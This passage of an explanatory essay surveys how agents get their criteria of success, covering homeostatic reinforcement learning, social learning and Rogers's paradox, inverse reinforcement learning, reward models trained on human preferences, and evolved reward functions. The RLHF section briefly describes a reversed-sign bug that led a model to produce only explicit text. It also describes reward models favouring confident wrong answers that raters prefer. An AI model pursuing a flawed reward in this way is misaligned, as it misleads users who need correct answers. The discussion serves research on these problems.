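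None of these improvements gives the agent a reason to use its control for anything. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the measure concerns what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. A man with a full larder could make many different meals, but empowerment gives him a reason to eat only to the extent that hunger would weaken him.

Empowerment should track survival fairly well, since death reduces it to zero, but it tracks reproduction much less well. A baby greatly restricts what its parents can do for several years, so a parent who cared only about having options would do better to abandon it.

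### Keeping the body stable

Homeostasis is the regulation of internal variables, such as temperature and blood sugar, within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned it into a reward. They define an animal's drive D as the distance between its present state and its ideal state:

D = (Σ |h\* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

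where h is the level of one variable, h\* is its setpoint, or ideal level, and the sum runs over all the variables. The numbers n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. The reward for any outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The table shows the reward for one unit of food when n is 4 and m is 2.

| Units short of food | Units short of water | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
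|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 4.3 |

The same meal is worth more to a hungrier animal and less to one that is also thirsty, and it is unpleasant to one that is full. These values change with the animal's needs, unlike the fixed weights in the campfire example.

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that discounts later rewards gets the most reward from exactly the behaviour that minimizes its discounted deviations from the setpoints. Without discounting, only the first and last states would matter, so a route that nearly killed the animal would be as good as a safe one.

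The model also explains how animals prepare for a disturbance before it happens. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated animal learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept it closer to its setpoint.

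An animal cannot wait for digestion to find out how much a meal has helped. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates the benefit from taste and smell. This would explain why food injected into a vein is not rewarding, and why animals like saccharin, which has no calories. The estimate is a proxy, and earlier learning or evolution has to provide it.

Other researchers have extended the model. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to how dopamine responses to salt depend on need and taste. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* combines it with neural networks to study nutrition over longer periods.

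Hamidi and Deacon think a drive works more like a limit to respect than a quantity to maximize, because bodily variables have lethal limits. An animal that must gather food while keeping its average risk within a set limit may do best to forage on a random half of its opportunities. No ordinary reward can make choosing at random strictly better than every fixed rule, so no single reward represents that goal exactly.

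Homeostasis requires the designer to specify more than surprise, curiosity or empowerment does. The designer has to choose the variables, their setpoints, the two exponents and the initial guesses about taste. The formula works with any setpoint, so an animal with a setpoint of 50°C would learn to overheat itself as competently as a normal animal learns to stay at 37°C. Keramati and Gutkin treat the setpoints and exponents as free parameters that evolution determines, and Hamidi and Deacon likewise observe that homeostatic theories ultimately rely on evolution to set them. Researchers can also have a computer search for rewards of this kind, but they must then give the search its own measure of success.

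Homeostasis probably tracks survival better than the other three objectives, but it does not track inclusive fitness. A hungry mother who gives her last food to her child moves further from her own setpoints, so the gift counts as a loss in the model. For the gift to be rewarding, her drive would need to include the child's condition, a setpoint for it, and some way to tell which child is hers.

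## Taking a criterion of success from other people

The hungry mother might not need a built-in concern for her child if she could acquire that concern from other people. Perhaps her own mother let her eat first, and her neighbours praise women who do the same. A general learner might pick up all its standards by copying people who already have them.

Tooby and Cosmides reject this reply on two grounds. First, they argue that copying helps only if the people being copied have already solved the problem, so anyone who says that useful knowledge comes from the social world still has to explain how it got there. Second, they object to theories in which children learn where their interests lie from people whose interests conflict with theirs, who can include their own parents and siblings.

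### A favour between sister and brother

As an earlier example showed, selection can favour different answers from a woman, her full brother and their mother about whether she should help him. Suppose he asks for help that would leave her with the equivalent of three fewer offspring and him with four more. The table shows both amounts weighted by relatedness.

| Person | Sister's loss, weighted | Brother's gain, weighted | Net effect | Selection favours |
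|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 1 × 3 = 3 | ½ × 4 = 2 | −1 | refusing |
| Brother | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | 1 × 4 = 4 | +2.5 | asking for help |
| Mother | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | ½ × 4 = 2 | +0.5 | urging her to help |

At this cost, helping benefits the sister's genes only if her brother gains more than 6. It benefits her mother's genes if he gains more than 3, and his own if he gains more than 1.5. A girl who learned generosity from her mother's approval would therefore help too often, losing up to 1.5 offspring's worth of inclusive fitness each time her brother's gain fell between 3 and 6.

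Cosmides and Tooby argue that the sister can't observe anything that would correct her. She can feel her hunger after giving food away and see that her brother looks healthier, but she can't learn from this how much hunger a given improvement in his health is worth. The births that would settle the question come years later and have many other causes.

Cosmides and Tooby add that she could not learn the rule from anyone in the situation. This holds even if we include a husband, who is unrelated to her brother and whose genes would benefit if she refused every time. The right answer lies somewhere between his advice and her mother's, but she has no way to find out where.

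The objection is much weaker where interests coincide. A mother gains nothing if her daughter eats a poisonous berry, so the daughter can safely trust her about food. The daughter could also ignore what people tell her about favours and copy what other sisters do. That would give her the right threshold if those sisters had it, but it wouldn't explain how they got it.

The table also shows only what selection favours, not whether real sisters insist on a gain of 6. If they turned out to be as generous as their mothers would like, learning from mothers would be a good explanation.

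### When nobody checks

In 1987 Cosmides and Tooby also asked why anyone would learn by risky trial and error if they could watch others do it instead. The experimenters would then die out and leave nobody worth watching. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, worked through a similar problem with an imaginary animal called the snerdwump.

In each generation of snerdwumps, one of two behaviours is right. The right one adds b to a baseline fitness w, and the wrong one subtracts b. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves which is right, at a cost of b × c. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a probability u that something disturbs the environment, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right. If copying is free and p is the proportion of copiers, the two kinds of snerdwump have these fitnesses:

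individual learner = w + b(1 − c)

copier = w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Rogers draws the curves for w = b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8. Individual learners then always have a fitness of 1.1. A lone copier has a fitness of 1.2, because everyone it might copy has learned individually. If all snerdwumps copy, their information is too old to be useful, and their fitness falls to 1. Selection therefore increases the number of copiers only until the two kinds are equally fit, which happens when about 56% of the population copies. The copiers are then right 55% of the time, hardly better than chance, but they don't lose fitness by learning for themselves. Average fitness is 1.1, the same as if no snerdwumps copied.

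This result, known as Rogers's paradox, supports Tooby and Cosmides. The individual learners have a perfect test of which behaviour is right, and the copiers rely on the results, so copying can spread the benefit of a criterion of success but can't replace the criterion.

Human culture has clearly done more for people than this, so Rogers lists what the model leaves out. In the model, successful snerdwumps are no more likely than others to be copied, and no snerdwump improves on what it copies or checks whether it is any good. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) studied learners that copy first and work things out for themselves only if the result is unsatisfactory. They found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning.

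With Rogers's numbers, if all snerdwumps learn critically, the previous generation's behaviour is still right 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, they lose 0.9 in fitness finding the right one. Average fitness rises to 2 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.64, provided that checking doesn't reduce fitness. But a critical learner needs a criterion of its own to tell that a result is unsatisfactory.

### Manioc and kayaks

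Sometimes a learner's own criterion gives the wrong answer. Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds many people in the dry tropics. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains, in a passage that appears in University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, that some varieties release cyanide when eaten, which can poison people at once or over a long period. Leaching and toasting the root for long enough makes it safe. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* reports that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm in the long run. A cook who skipped a step would save herself work and serve a dinner that tasted fine, so the shorter method would be better by every standard she could apply that evening.

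Traditions can nevertheless improve without anyone noticing the harm. Suppose families that process manioc thoroughly are healthier and so have slightly more children to copy them. If this raises the ratio of thorough to careless cooks by 5% in each generation, thorough cooks will go from 1% of the population to 99% in

ln(99 × 99) / ln(1.05) ≈ 188 generations

If young cooks also prefer to copy healthy families, the advantage might be 20%, and the change would take about 50 generations. No cook could detect a 5% difference from her own experience, just as she could not judge which fruit to eat by counting her grandchildren.

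Cosmides and Tooby wrote that only evolutionary biologists, divine beings or natural selection could assess such consequences. Cultural evolution produces good designs much as selection on genes does, but it acts on practices that people learn from each other. Boyd and Richerson make this their main reply to evolutionary psychology in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*.

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that people could not have adapted to so many habitats without learning from each other, and uses the kayak as an example. Arctic hunters needed a boat fast enough to get close to seals, and some of their kayaks weighed less than 15 kilograms. People have no innate module for building kayaks, and no single inventor could have worked out the whole design. Each builder copied an existing boat and perhaps changed one detail, and these small improvements added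 up over at least 80 generations.

But Boyd and Richerson grant that the builders needed an evolved "guidance system" to recognize that a boat that floats and is easy to paddle is better than one that leaks. They write that without a dislike of bitter tastes and many similar preferences, cultural evolution would lose its connection to genetic evolution. So the kayak shows how a few evolved standards can produce a very specific design, but not where those standards come from.

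Manioc is a better case for culture as a source of standards, because the cook's own standards mislead her. However, it is unclear how blindly people follow the recipe. Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* criticizes the use of manioc as the standard example of blind faith in tradition. Cooks may have kept many of the steps because they made the food taste better, though taste could not have led them to remove the last traces of cyanide.

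Experiments have not settled the matter either. Maxime Derex and colleagues had people adjust weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, then pass their results to the next person. The wheels improved along the chain, but the participants' understanding of them did not. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* compares this study with two later versions and concludes that social learning cannot be separated from causal reasoning. In any case, the participants could measure the wheel's speed and knew that faster was better, so these experiments are closer to the kayak case than to the manioc case.

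Cultural traits can also spread because people copy them, even if they don't raise people's inclusive fitness. A celibate sect can last as long as it attracts converts. Boyd and Richerson accept this as a drawback of culture, because people must be fairly credulous to learn things they could never check, and credulous people also pick up harmful beliefs.

### Whom to copy

A copier must also choose whom to copy. Preferring successful people requires some idea of success, such as a full larder or healthy children. Preferring people others admire requires less, because the copier can watch who gets attention. *Dual Inheritance Theory*, a handbook chapter on how genes and culture evolve together, cites studies of how innovations spread and reports that people tend to follow local leaders with high status, respect and many connections.

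A learner can follow the majority without a criterion of success, because it only has to count. Suppose each child asks three random adults whether they soak their manioc and does what most of them do. If 60% of adults soak it, each child has a 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65% chance of doing so, and the practice eventually becomes universal. If only 40% soak it, the chance is 35%, and the practice eventually dies out. Following the majority therefore preserves good practices only if something else has already made them common.

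That may happen often enough for uncritical copying to be worthwhile. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Eriksson, Miu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tournament between computer programs that had to decide when to learn something new and when to improve what they already knew. The payoffs from improved behaviours rose as the players converged on a few successful ones, which favoured conformity and blind copying. But the organisers had defined the payoffs, so the players were copying behaviour that a fixed standard had already shaped.

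Researchers disagree about whether people's preferences for copying admired people and majorities evolved genetically. Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Biological adaptations for culture*, objects that people can be prone to do something that natural selection did not shape them to do. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that much of people's ability to learn from others is itself learned. For example, when parents copy a baby's expressions, the baby can come to associate the sight of a smile with the feeling of making one, and later use such links to imitate. Adults can also teach children whom to copy, for instance by telling them to watch the best boat builder.

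Heyes still holds that infants start with general learning mechanisms, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a motivation to engage with other people. If she is right, rules about whom to copy need not come first, but something has to make other people matter to the child. In principle, a wish to do as others do would be enough, and it would not be specific to any domain. But a child with no other values would accept her mother's view of favours, or her brother's. Tooby and Cosmides argue that selection would act strongly against a mind with no resistance to exploitation, and the table illustrates a possible reason.

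### Inferring what people want

A girl who copies her aunt's way of soaking manioc has learned the steps but not their purpose. To judge a new method, she would have to work out what her aunt is trying to achieve. Computer scientists call the machine version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for a reward that would explain the behaviour it observes.

Many methods assume that people choose better options more often, with occasional random mistakes. A common formula makes the probability of an option proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If a woman picks berries over mushrooms 88% of the time, the program infers that berries are worth ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2 units more to her.

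But people also make systematic mistakes. If a man stays up late every night and regrets it every morning, such a program will conclude that he values staying up more than sleep. To avoid this, it has to infer both what he wants and how well he pursues it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Here are two accounts of a woman who eats berries:

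- She values eating them at +1 and leaving them at 0, and picks the higher value.
- She values eating them at −1 and leaving them at 0, and picks the lower value.

Both accounts predict that she will eat the berries. Watching her for longer does not help us choose between them, because we can reverse the value of everything else she chooses or avoids in the same way. Any reward function fits her behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner.

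A machine that acts on the wrong account could do a great deal of harm. Suppose it has to choose between two dishes, each worth between −1 and 1 to her. If it always serves the first, she may lose 2 points by getting a dish worth −1 instead of one worth 1. If it tosses a coin, her expected loss in the worst case is 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

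### Why simplicity does not settle it

A preference for simple explanations does not help us choose between the two accounts of the woman, although it helps with many prediction problems, as the work on neural networks showed. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a few symbols to a program, so the two accounts are almost equally simple.

Some absurd accounts are probably simpler than the sensible one. In one, the woman wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment and never makes a mistake. These accounts need little more than a description of her behaviour, while a sensible account must also specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are, which takes a lot of detail. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking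 about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This second part of the argument is less secure than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. But they would already have to know which account was sensible to choose a language that favored it.

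### Which assumptions would help

People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must therefore share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observing behaviour. Some ordinary assumptions of this kind would rule out the absurd accounts of the woman with the berries.

| Account of the woman | Assumption that excludes it |
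|---|---|
| She picks whatever she values least | She dislikes being burned, and she chooses food in the same way as she avoids fire |
| She follows a fixed routine | What she wants affects what she does |
| She wants exactly what she does at every moment | Some of her choices are mistakes |

Hardly anyone would dispute these assumptions, but they are consistent with many accounts that differ over how large her mistakes are. A program could narrow these down by learning about people's biases from tasks in which it already knows what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann think a promising approach is to start with a planner that makes only random mistakes and then adjust it to fit a person's systematic ones. This works only to the extent that the person is already close to rational.

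A child could get the assumption about burns from her own case, since she knows that burns hurt her and takes other people to be like her. If people begin to understand each other this way, they use their own criterion of success to work out other people's, so they can't have got all of their own criterion from other people.

A language model has another source, because people write a great deal about what they want and regret. It can learn to predict which choices people will judge to be mistakes, and so pick up many of their shared assumptions. But a model could know what people want without trying to provide it.

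### Human preference data

Developers usually close this gap by training a model on human preferences. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A reinforcement learning program then adjusts the original model to earn higher scores. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, without writing a definition of a backflip.

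The reward model is a learned criterion of success, and it can be far more detailed than anything its designers could write down. The same learning procedure would work for backflips, poems or medical advice, so this is a real case of a general learner taking its standards from other people. But the designers decide that the scores count as reward and that higher is better. In 2019 OpenAI researchers reported that a programming error had reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model. The people rating its output had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model, though trained on accurate information about their preferences, learned to produce only that kind of text.

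The formula also makes the normative assumption that people's choices are accurate apart from random mistakes. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model will score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4, and more comparisons of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. The raters' interests may also differ from those of the people who will use the model. A patient who asks about a drug needs a correct answer, but a rater paid per comparison has a reason to pick whichever answer looks right at a glance.

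## Experiments in which reward functions are evolved or learned

Natural selection gave animals their standards without anyone to rate them, whereas the people who rate a model's answers already have preferences. Researchers have imitated natural selection by having a computer try many reward functions and keep the ones whose learners do best.

These experiments have two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns during one simulated lifetime from the rewards it receives. In the outer loop, a slower process scores whole lifetimes, keeps the reward functions that produced the best ones, and often varies them before the next round. Researchers usually call this score fitness, even when it measures something unrelated to reproduction, such as the number of meals an agent eats in its life.

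The outer loop often passes on the reward function but not what earlier agents learned from it, much as a child inherits a taste for sweetness but has to learn where to find berries. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023) call a method Darwinian if it evolves a learner's settings but restarts the learning in each generation. They consider such methods inefficient because each generation loses what the previous one learned. But restarting also means that whatever the outer loop passes on has to be useful to a beginner.

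### A world of plants and carnivores

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early experiment of this kind. Its simulated animals lived on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees for shelter, and walls. Each animal inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the animal sensed into a number rating its situation, and it stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the animal's moves and changed through learning. If a move led to a situation with a higher rating, the animal became more likely to repeat that move in similar situations.

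Suppose an animal's evaluation network rates an empty square at 0.2 and a square beside a plant at 0.7. Stepping toward the plant then raises the rating by 0.5, so the animal learns to approach plants. If a mutation makes the network rate carnivores at 0.9, the animal learns to approach carnivores in the same way, and it will probably die before it can pass the mutation on.

Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them. This makes sense because learning alone cannot correct an evaluation network that rates carnivores highly, and without learning an animal cannot adjust its behaviour during its life.

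The review *Learning and evolution* uses this work to explain how experience could guide an animal. Evolution may be able to turn what an animal senses into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself. The animals in Ackley and Littman's world generated their own signals, but with a network they had inherited.

Ackley and Littman's experiment does not show how much an animal has to inherit. An animal that values only the taste of plants could learn that standing beside one is good, whereas their evaluation networks could supply that rating from birth. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) make this criticism in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, saying that the experiment evolved secondary rewards, or derived values, directly. They wanted to evolve the primary rewards, or final values, and leave the secondary ones to learning.

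### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto also gave the two-loop design a precise definition. It starts with a particular learner, a set of reward functions the learner could use, and a range of environments it might be born into. The optimal reward function is

r\* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

where h is the history of a whole lifetime spent learning from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. E is the average over all the environments, weighted by how likely each one is, and over the chance events within them.

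For example, suppose an agent that learns from reward X leaves 10 offspring in a valley but only 2 on a coast, while an agent that learns from reward Y leaves 7 in either place. If valleys and coasts are equally common, Y is optimal, with an average of 7 offspring against 6 for X. If 80% of agents are born in valleys, X is optimal, with an average of 8.4 against 7 for Y.

The definition ranks rewards only by their results, so the optimal reward need not resemble fitness. The candidates always include one that rewards fitness directly, for instance by giving one point for each birth. The best reward therefore cannot do worse than this one, and it would not be surprising if a search through thousands of candidates found one that did slightly better. The interesting questions are how much better the best reward does and what it rewards.

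### Hunger and thirst

Singh and colleagues simulated an agent in a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and their locations varied from one lifetime to the next. Eating ended the agent's hunger for one time step. Drinking ended its thirst, which then had a 10% chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent could not eat.

Fitness was the number of steps, in a lifetime of 75,000, on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking water did not count toward fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the best one.

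| Agent's state | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus lost an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst by itself did not affect its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way. If the penalty was too large, the agent stayed well watered but did not eat often enough. The two lower rows, with their seemingly odd higher reward for being fed and thirsty, probably mattered much less than the upper ones because the agent was so rarely fed.

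The agent could have learned the value of water without a built-in dislike of thirst, by the same kind of temporal-difference learning that gave value to the path to the berries. But it would first have had to find the right sequence of actions by chance. The built-in dislike gave it a reason to go to the water from the start.

Water was useful in every environment in the experiment, so the outer loop could build its value into the reward. But the water's location differed between lifetimes, so each agent had to learn it in the inner loop. Cosmides and Tooby expected natural selection to contribute the first kind of knowledge, about relationships that hold across many lives.

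### Playing with boxes

In another experiment from the same paper, the agent got its food from two boxes. It had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so nothing the agent did in the first half could raise its fitness directly.

The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box more rewarding than most other things a hungry agent could do. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward could only begin to learn that opening boxes led to food once it appeared.

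In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues interpret this as a simple model of play. They conclude that the distinction between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a result is one of degree. Sex is more closely related to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it. Someone designing this agent's reward by hand might well have left out play, since it brings no food for half the agent's lifetime.

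The researchers' design somewhat favoured their result. They set the rate at which open boxes closed so that an agent would eat more by running between the two boxes than by waiting at one. They also decided that the reward could depend on hunger and on whether each box was open. The search determined how much each of these counted, but it could not have added a way to detect boxes.

### Why a limited learner needs a different reward

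The largest difference between fitness and the best reward appeared when an agent hunted worms in a maze of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could detect a worm only when on the same square. It kept no record of where it had looked, and its model of the world led it to expect food wherever it had found food before.

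Singh and colleagues let the reward combine eating and novelty. The novelty term was close to 1 if the agent had not recently taken the same action in the same place, and 0 if it had just done so. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a lifetime of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
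| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime, far fewer than an agent rewarded for nothing. It got stuck waiting for food that its faulty model predicted. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, which kept the agent moving through the corridors. Unlike the curiosity-driven programs in the Atari games, this agent was also rewarded for food, and the search had set the relative weights of the two rewards.

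In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested whether the agent's limits explained the difference. They used the same maze but let the agent detect the worm from anywhere, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that planned zero steps ahead moved at random whatever its reward was. An agent that planned at least eight steps ahead could always work out a route to the worm, and no other reward did better than rewarding only worms. Between those extremes, the added reward for novelty helped, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead would have.

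They also gave the agent that could not detect distant worms a better model, which kept track of where the agent had already looked. This agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The agent with the faulty model and the best reward ate 0.075, so the reward made up for much, but not all, of its poor memory.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion in theory, in a passage that Singh and colleagues quote. They argued that an agent that fully understood how the world worked would do better with a desire to maximize its expected number of descendants than with any desire for food or sex. An agent without that understanding would do better if it evolved to want the things that lead to descendants, such as food and sex.

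This is a stronger argument for a long core set than the one Tooby and colleagues drew from Hume. A separate value for water isn't logically necessary, because an agent that values only food can learn to value water. But agents that start with both values do better, so selection would favour them. The same argument implies that the best core set depends on the learner. An animal that plans further ahead or remembers more can do well with fewer built-in values, so we can't work out how many a species needs from its problems alone.

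The evidence comes from tiny simulated worlds, and the researchers chose the novelty term because they expected it to help. The experiments show that this advantage can exist and why, but they do not measure how many extra values real animals have.

### From exhaustive search to games

Trying every candidate reward function is possible only when there are few of them. In the hunger and thirst experiment, testing each of the 3,240 reward functions for just one lifetime takes 243 million steps. With 20 possible values for each of ten features, there would be about ten trillion reward functions to test.

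*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* builds on a method that avoids this by calculating how a small change to the reward would affect the agent's results, then adjusting the reward to improve them. The best reward is still defined as the one that leads the learner to earn the most of a second reward, which comes with the task.

Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) also used evolutionary search, but with more complex agents. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, the agents played the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The researchers divided the screen into three regions, the areas behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each candidate reward function assigned 0 or 1 to each region, and the agent received that value for every step the ball spent there. There were therefore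 eight possible candidates. The outer loop trained an agent on each candidate for a million steps at a time, tested it for another 100,000, dropped the worst performers and added new candidates.

The researchers ran this search with three different goals. The table shows the reward that survived for each.

| Goal of the outer loop | Behind opponent | Between paddles | Behind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
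| Score as many points as possible | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose as many points as possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the ball in play as long as possible | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would have chosen the same reward for scoring. The reward for losing is less obvious because it gives the agent nothing to learn from, but an agent that learns nothing loses nearly every point anyway. Several other candidates did about as well at losing, and the researchers broke ties at random, so this one was selected partly by luck.

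In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that an outer loop could also discover the learning rule itself, which determines how experience changes an agent's behaviour. Researchers normally write such rules by hand, as they did the temporal-difference formula. Oh and colleagues instead had a neural network produce the targets toward which agents updated their choices and predictions, without specifying what some of the predictions should be about. They adjusted this network so that a population of agents earned more reward across many games. A rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed all existing rules on that benchmark and did well on other benchmarks not used to discover it.

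The result from Oh and colleagues is strong evidence that a machine can find general learning procedures better than the ones people write. It does not bear in the same way on whether a learner can acquire its own criterion of success, because the game designers set the rewards, and the outer loop used those rewards to judge the learning rule.

### Rewarding an agent for its genes

A programmer can reward fitness itself instead of searching for a reward that leads to high fitness. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) rewarded each agent at every step with the sum of its kinship with every living agent, including itself, where kinship was the proportion of genes that two agents shared. An agent with two living children that each carried half its genes would receive 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. When an agent died, it received a final reward for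 the copies of its genes that would exist afterward, with later copies counting for less.

This is close to the rule that Cosmides and Tooby thought no animal could follow. Simulated agents can follow it because the computer has access to every agent's genes and can deliver the result at every step. Abrantes and colleagues write that the reward is "given by God" and so could exist only in a simulation.

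In their simpler world, five families competed for food, and each agent produced exact genetic copies of itself. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. As they became better at finding food, they had more children, met relatives more often and attacked them too. Later they learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food.

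These agents had no built-in rule for treating relatives, but each received its kinship with nearby agents as part of its input. They therefore learned how to use information about kinship without having to learn how to obtain it, which is the problem that Lieberman and colleagues' work on siblings addresses.

Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with a standard evolutionary algorithm that adjusted the agents' behaviour directly, without learning from rewards. Their method produced larger populations, and when the researchers put the best families from each method into one world, those from the evolutionary algorithm soon died out. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the evolutionary algorithm was not designed for worlds in which competitors keep changing.

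Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, tested whether learners would discover Hamilton's rule. They used 64 agents, one for each possible combination of six genes with two variants each. In every encounter, an agent could pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Its reward was

r = own payoff + h × partner's payoff

where h is the proportion of genes the two agents share. The agents could recognize each partner as an individual, but they received no information about the partner's genes.

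The agents learned to help a partner when the helper's loss (c) was less than the partner's gain (b) multiplied by the fraction of genes they shared (h). If the helper lost half as much as its partner gained, it helped a partner that shared four of its six genes, since 4/6 is more than 1/2, but not one that shared only two. When the researchers rewarded agents only for their own payoffs, none of them helped.

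The sister in Tooby and Cosmides's example could not find the right threshold for helping her brother from anything she observed, but these agents found theirs by trial and error, using a single general learning rule and no concept of kinship. They could do so because the reward arrived immediately and already weighted each partner's benefit correctly. The experiment thus confirms that a learner with accurate reports of its inclusive fitness could work out how to treat relatives, but the information about who the relatives were was built into the reward.

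The match with Hamilton's rule follows from the formula by simple algebra, so it was to be expected if the agents learned successfully. Shared genes also meant something different here than in Hamilton's biology. With two variants per gene, randomly chosen agents share half their genes on average, so these agents treated an average stranger as generously as Hamilton's rule predicts for a full sibling.

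### Where the outer loop gets its score

In the Pong experiment, the same procedure found one reward for winning and another for losing, and nothing in the procedure favoured either goal. These two-loop systems can discover a reward that no designer thought of, but they all need a score to tell a good lifetime from a bad one. In the other experiments, that score was food eaten or points in a game. Adding a third loop to choose the score would not help, because the third loop would need a score of its own.

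As in natural selection, nothing scored or ranked the animals in Ackley and Littman's simulated world. They reproduced if they gathered enough energy, and died if they starved or a carnivore caught them. The evaluation networks of the animals that reproduced became more common. Abrantes and colleagues describe fitness in open-ended worlds of this kind as "not defined anywhere", since it emerges from which agents survive and reproduce. When agents evolve together, the best reward for one depends on how the others behave, so fitness can keep changing and evolution may never settle on a final reward function.

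Open-ended replication doesn't need a predefined measure of success. Designs that make more copies of themselves become more common whether or not anything counts the copies, so a population can acquire standards of success that suit its world even if none existed beforehand.

In a simulation, however, the programmer's rules for birth and death largely determine what selection favours, as a score would. Because Ackley and Littman's animals needed energy to reproduce, selection favoured networks that led them to plants. If the animals could have reproduced only while touching a wall, selection would have favoured a liking for walls. The programmer determines this by writing the rules, even without foreseeing it. In nature, physics and other organisms set the conditions for survival and reproduction.

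Replicating the result also does not show that an individual can learn its own criterion of success. Each of Ackley and Littman's animals received its evaluation network at birth and could not revise it. The criterion evolved in the population over many generations, as Cosmides and Tooby think it did in our ancestors.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution needs explaining too, because selection requires things that already maintain and copy themselves. They propose that such things began as a set of molecules that help to produce one another and form a container around themselves. The container keeps the molecules together, and they rebuild it when it breaks. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting even though nobody set it that goal. This is a hypothesis about the origin of life, and Hamidi and Deacon admit that they have not shown how a similar process could start evolution in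 a brain.

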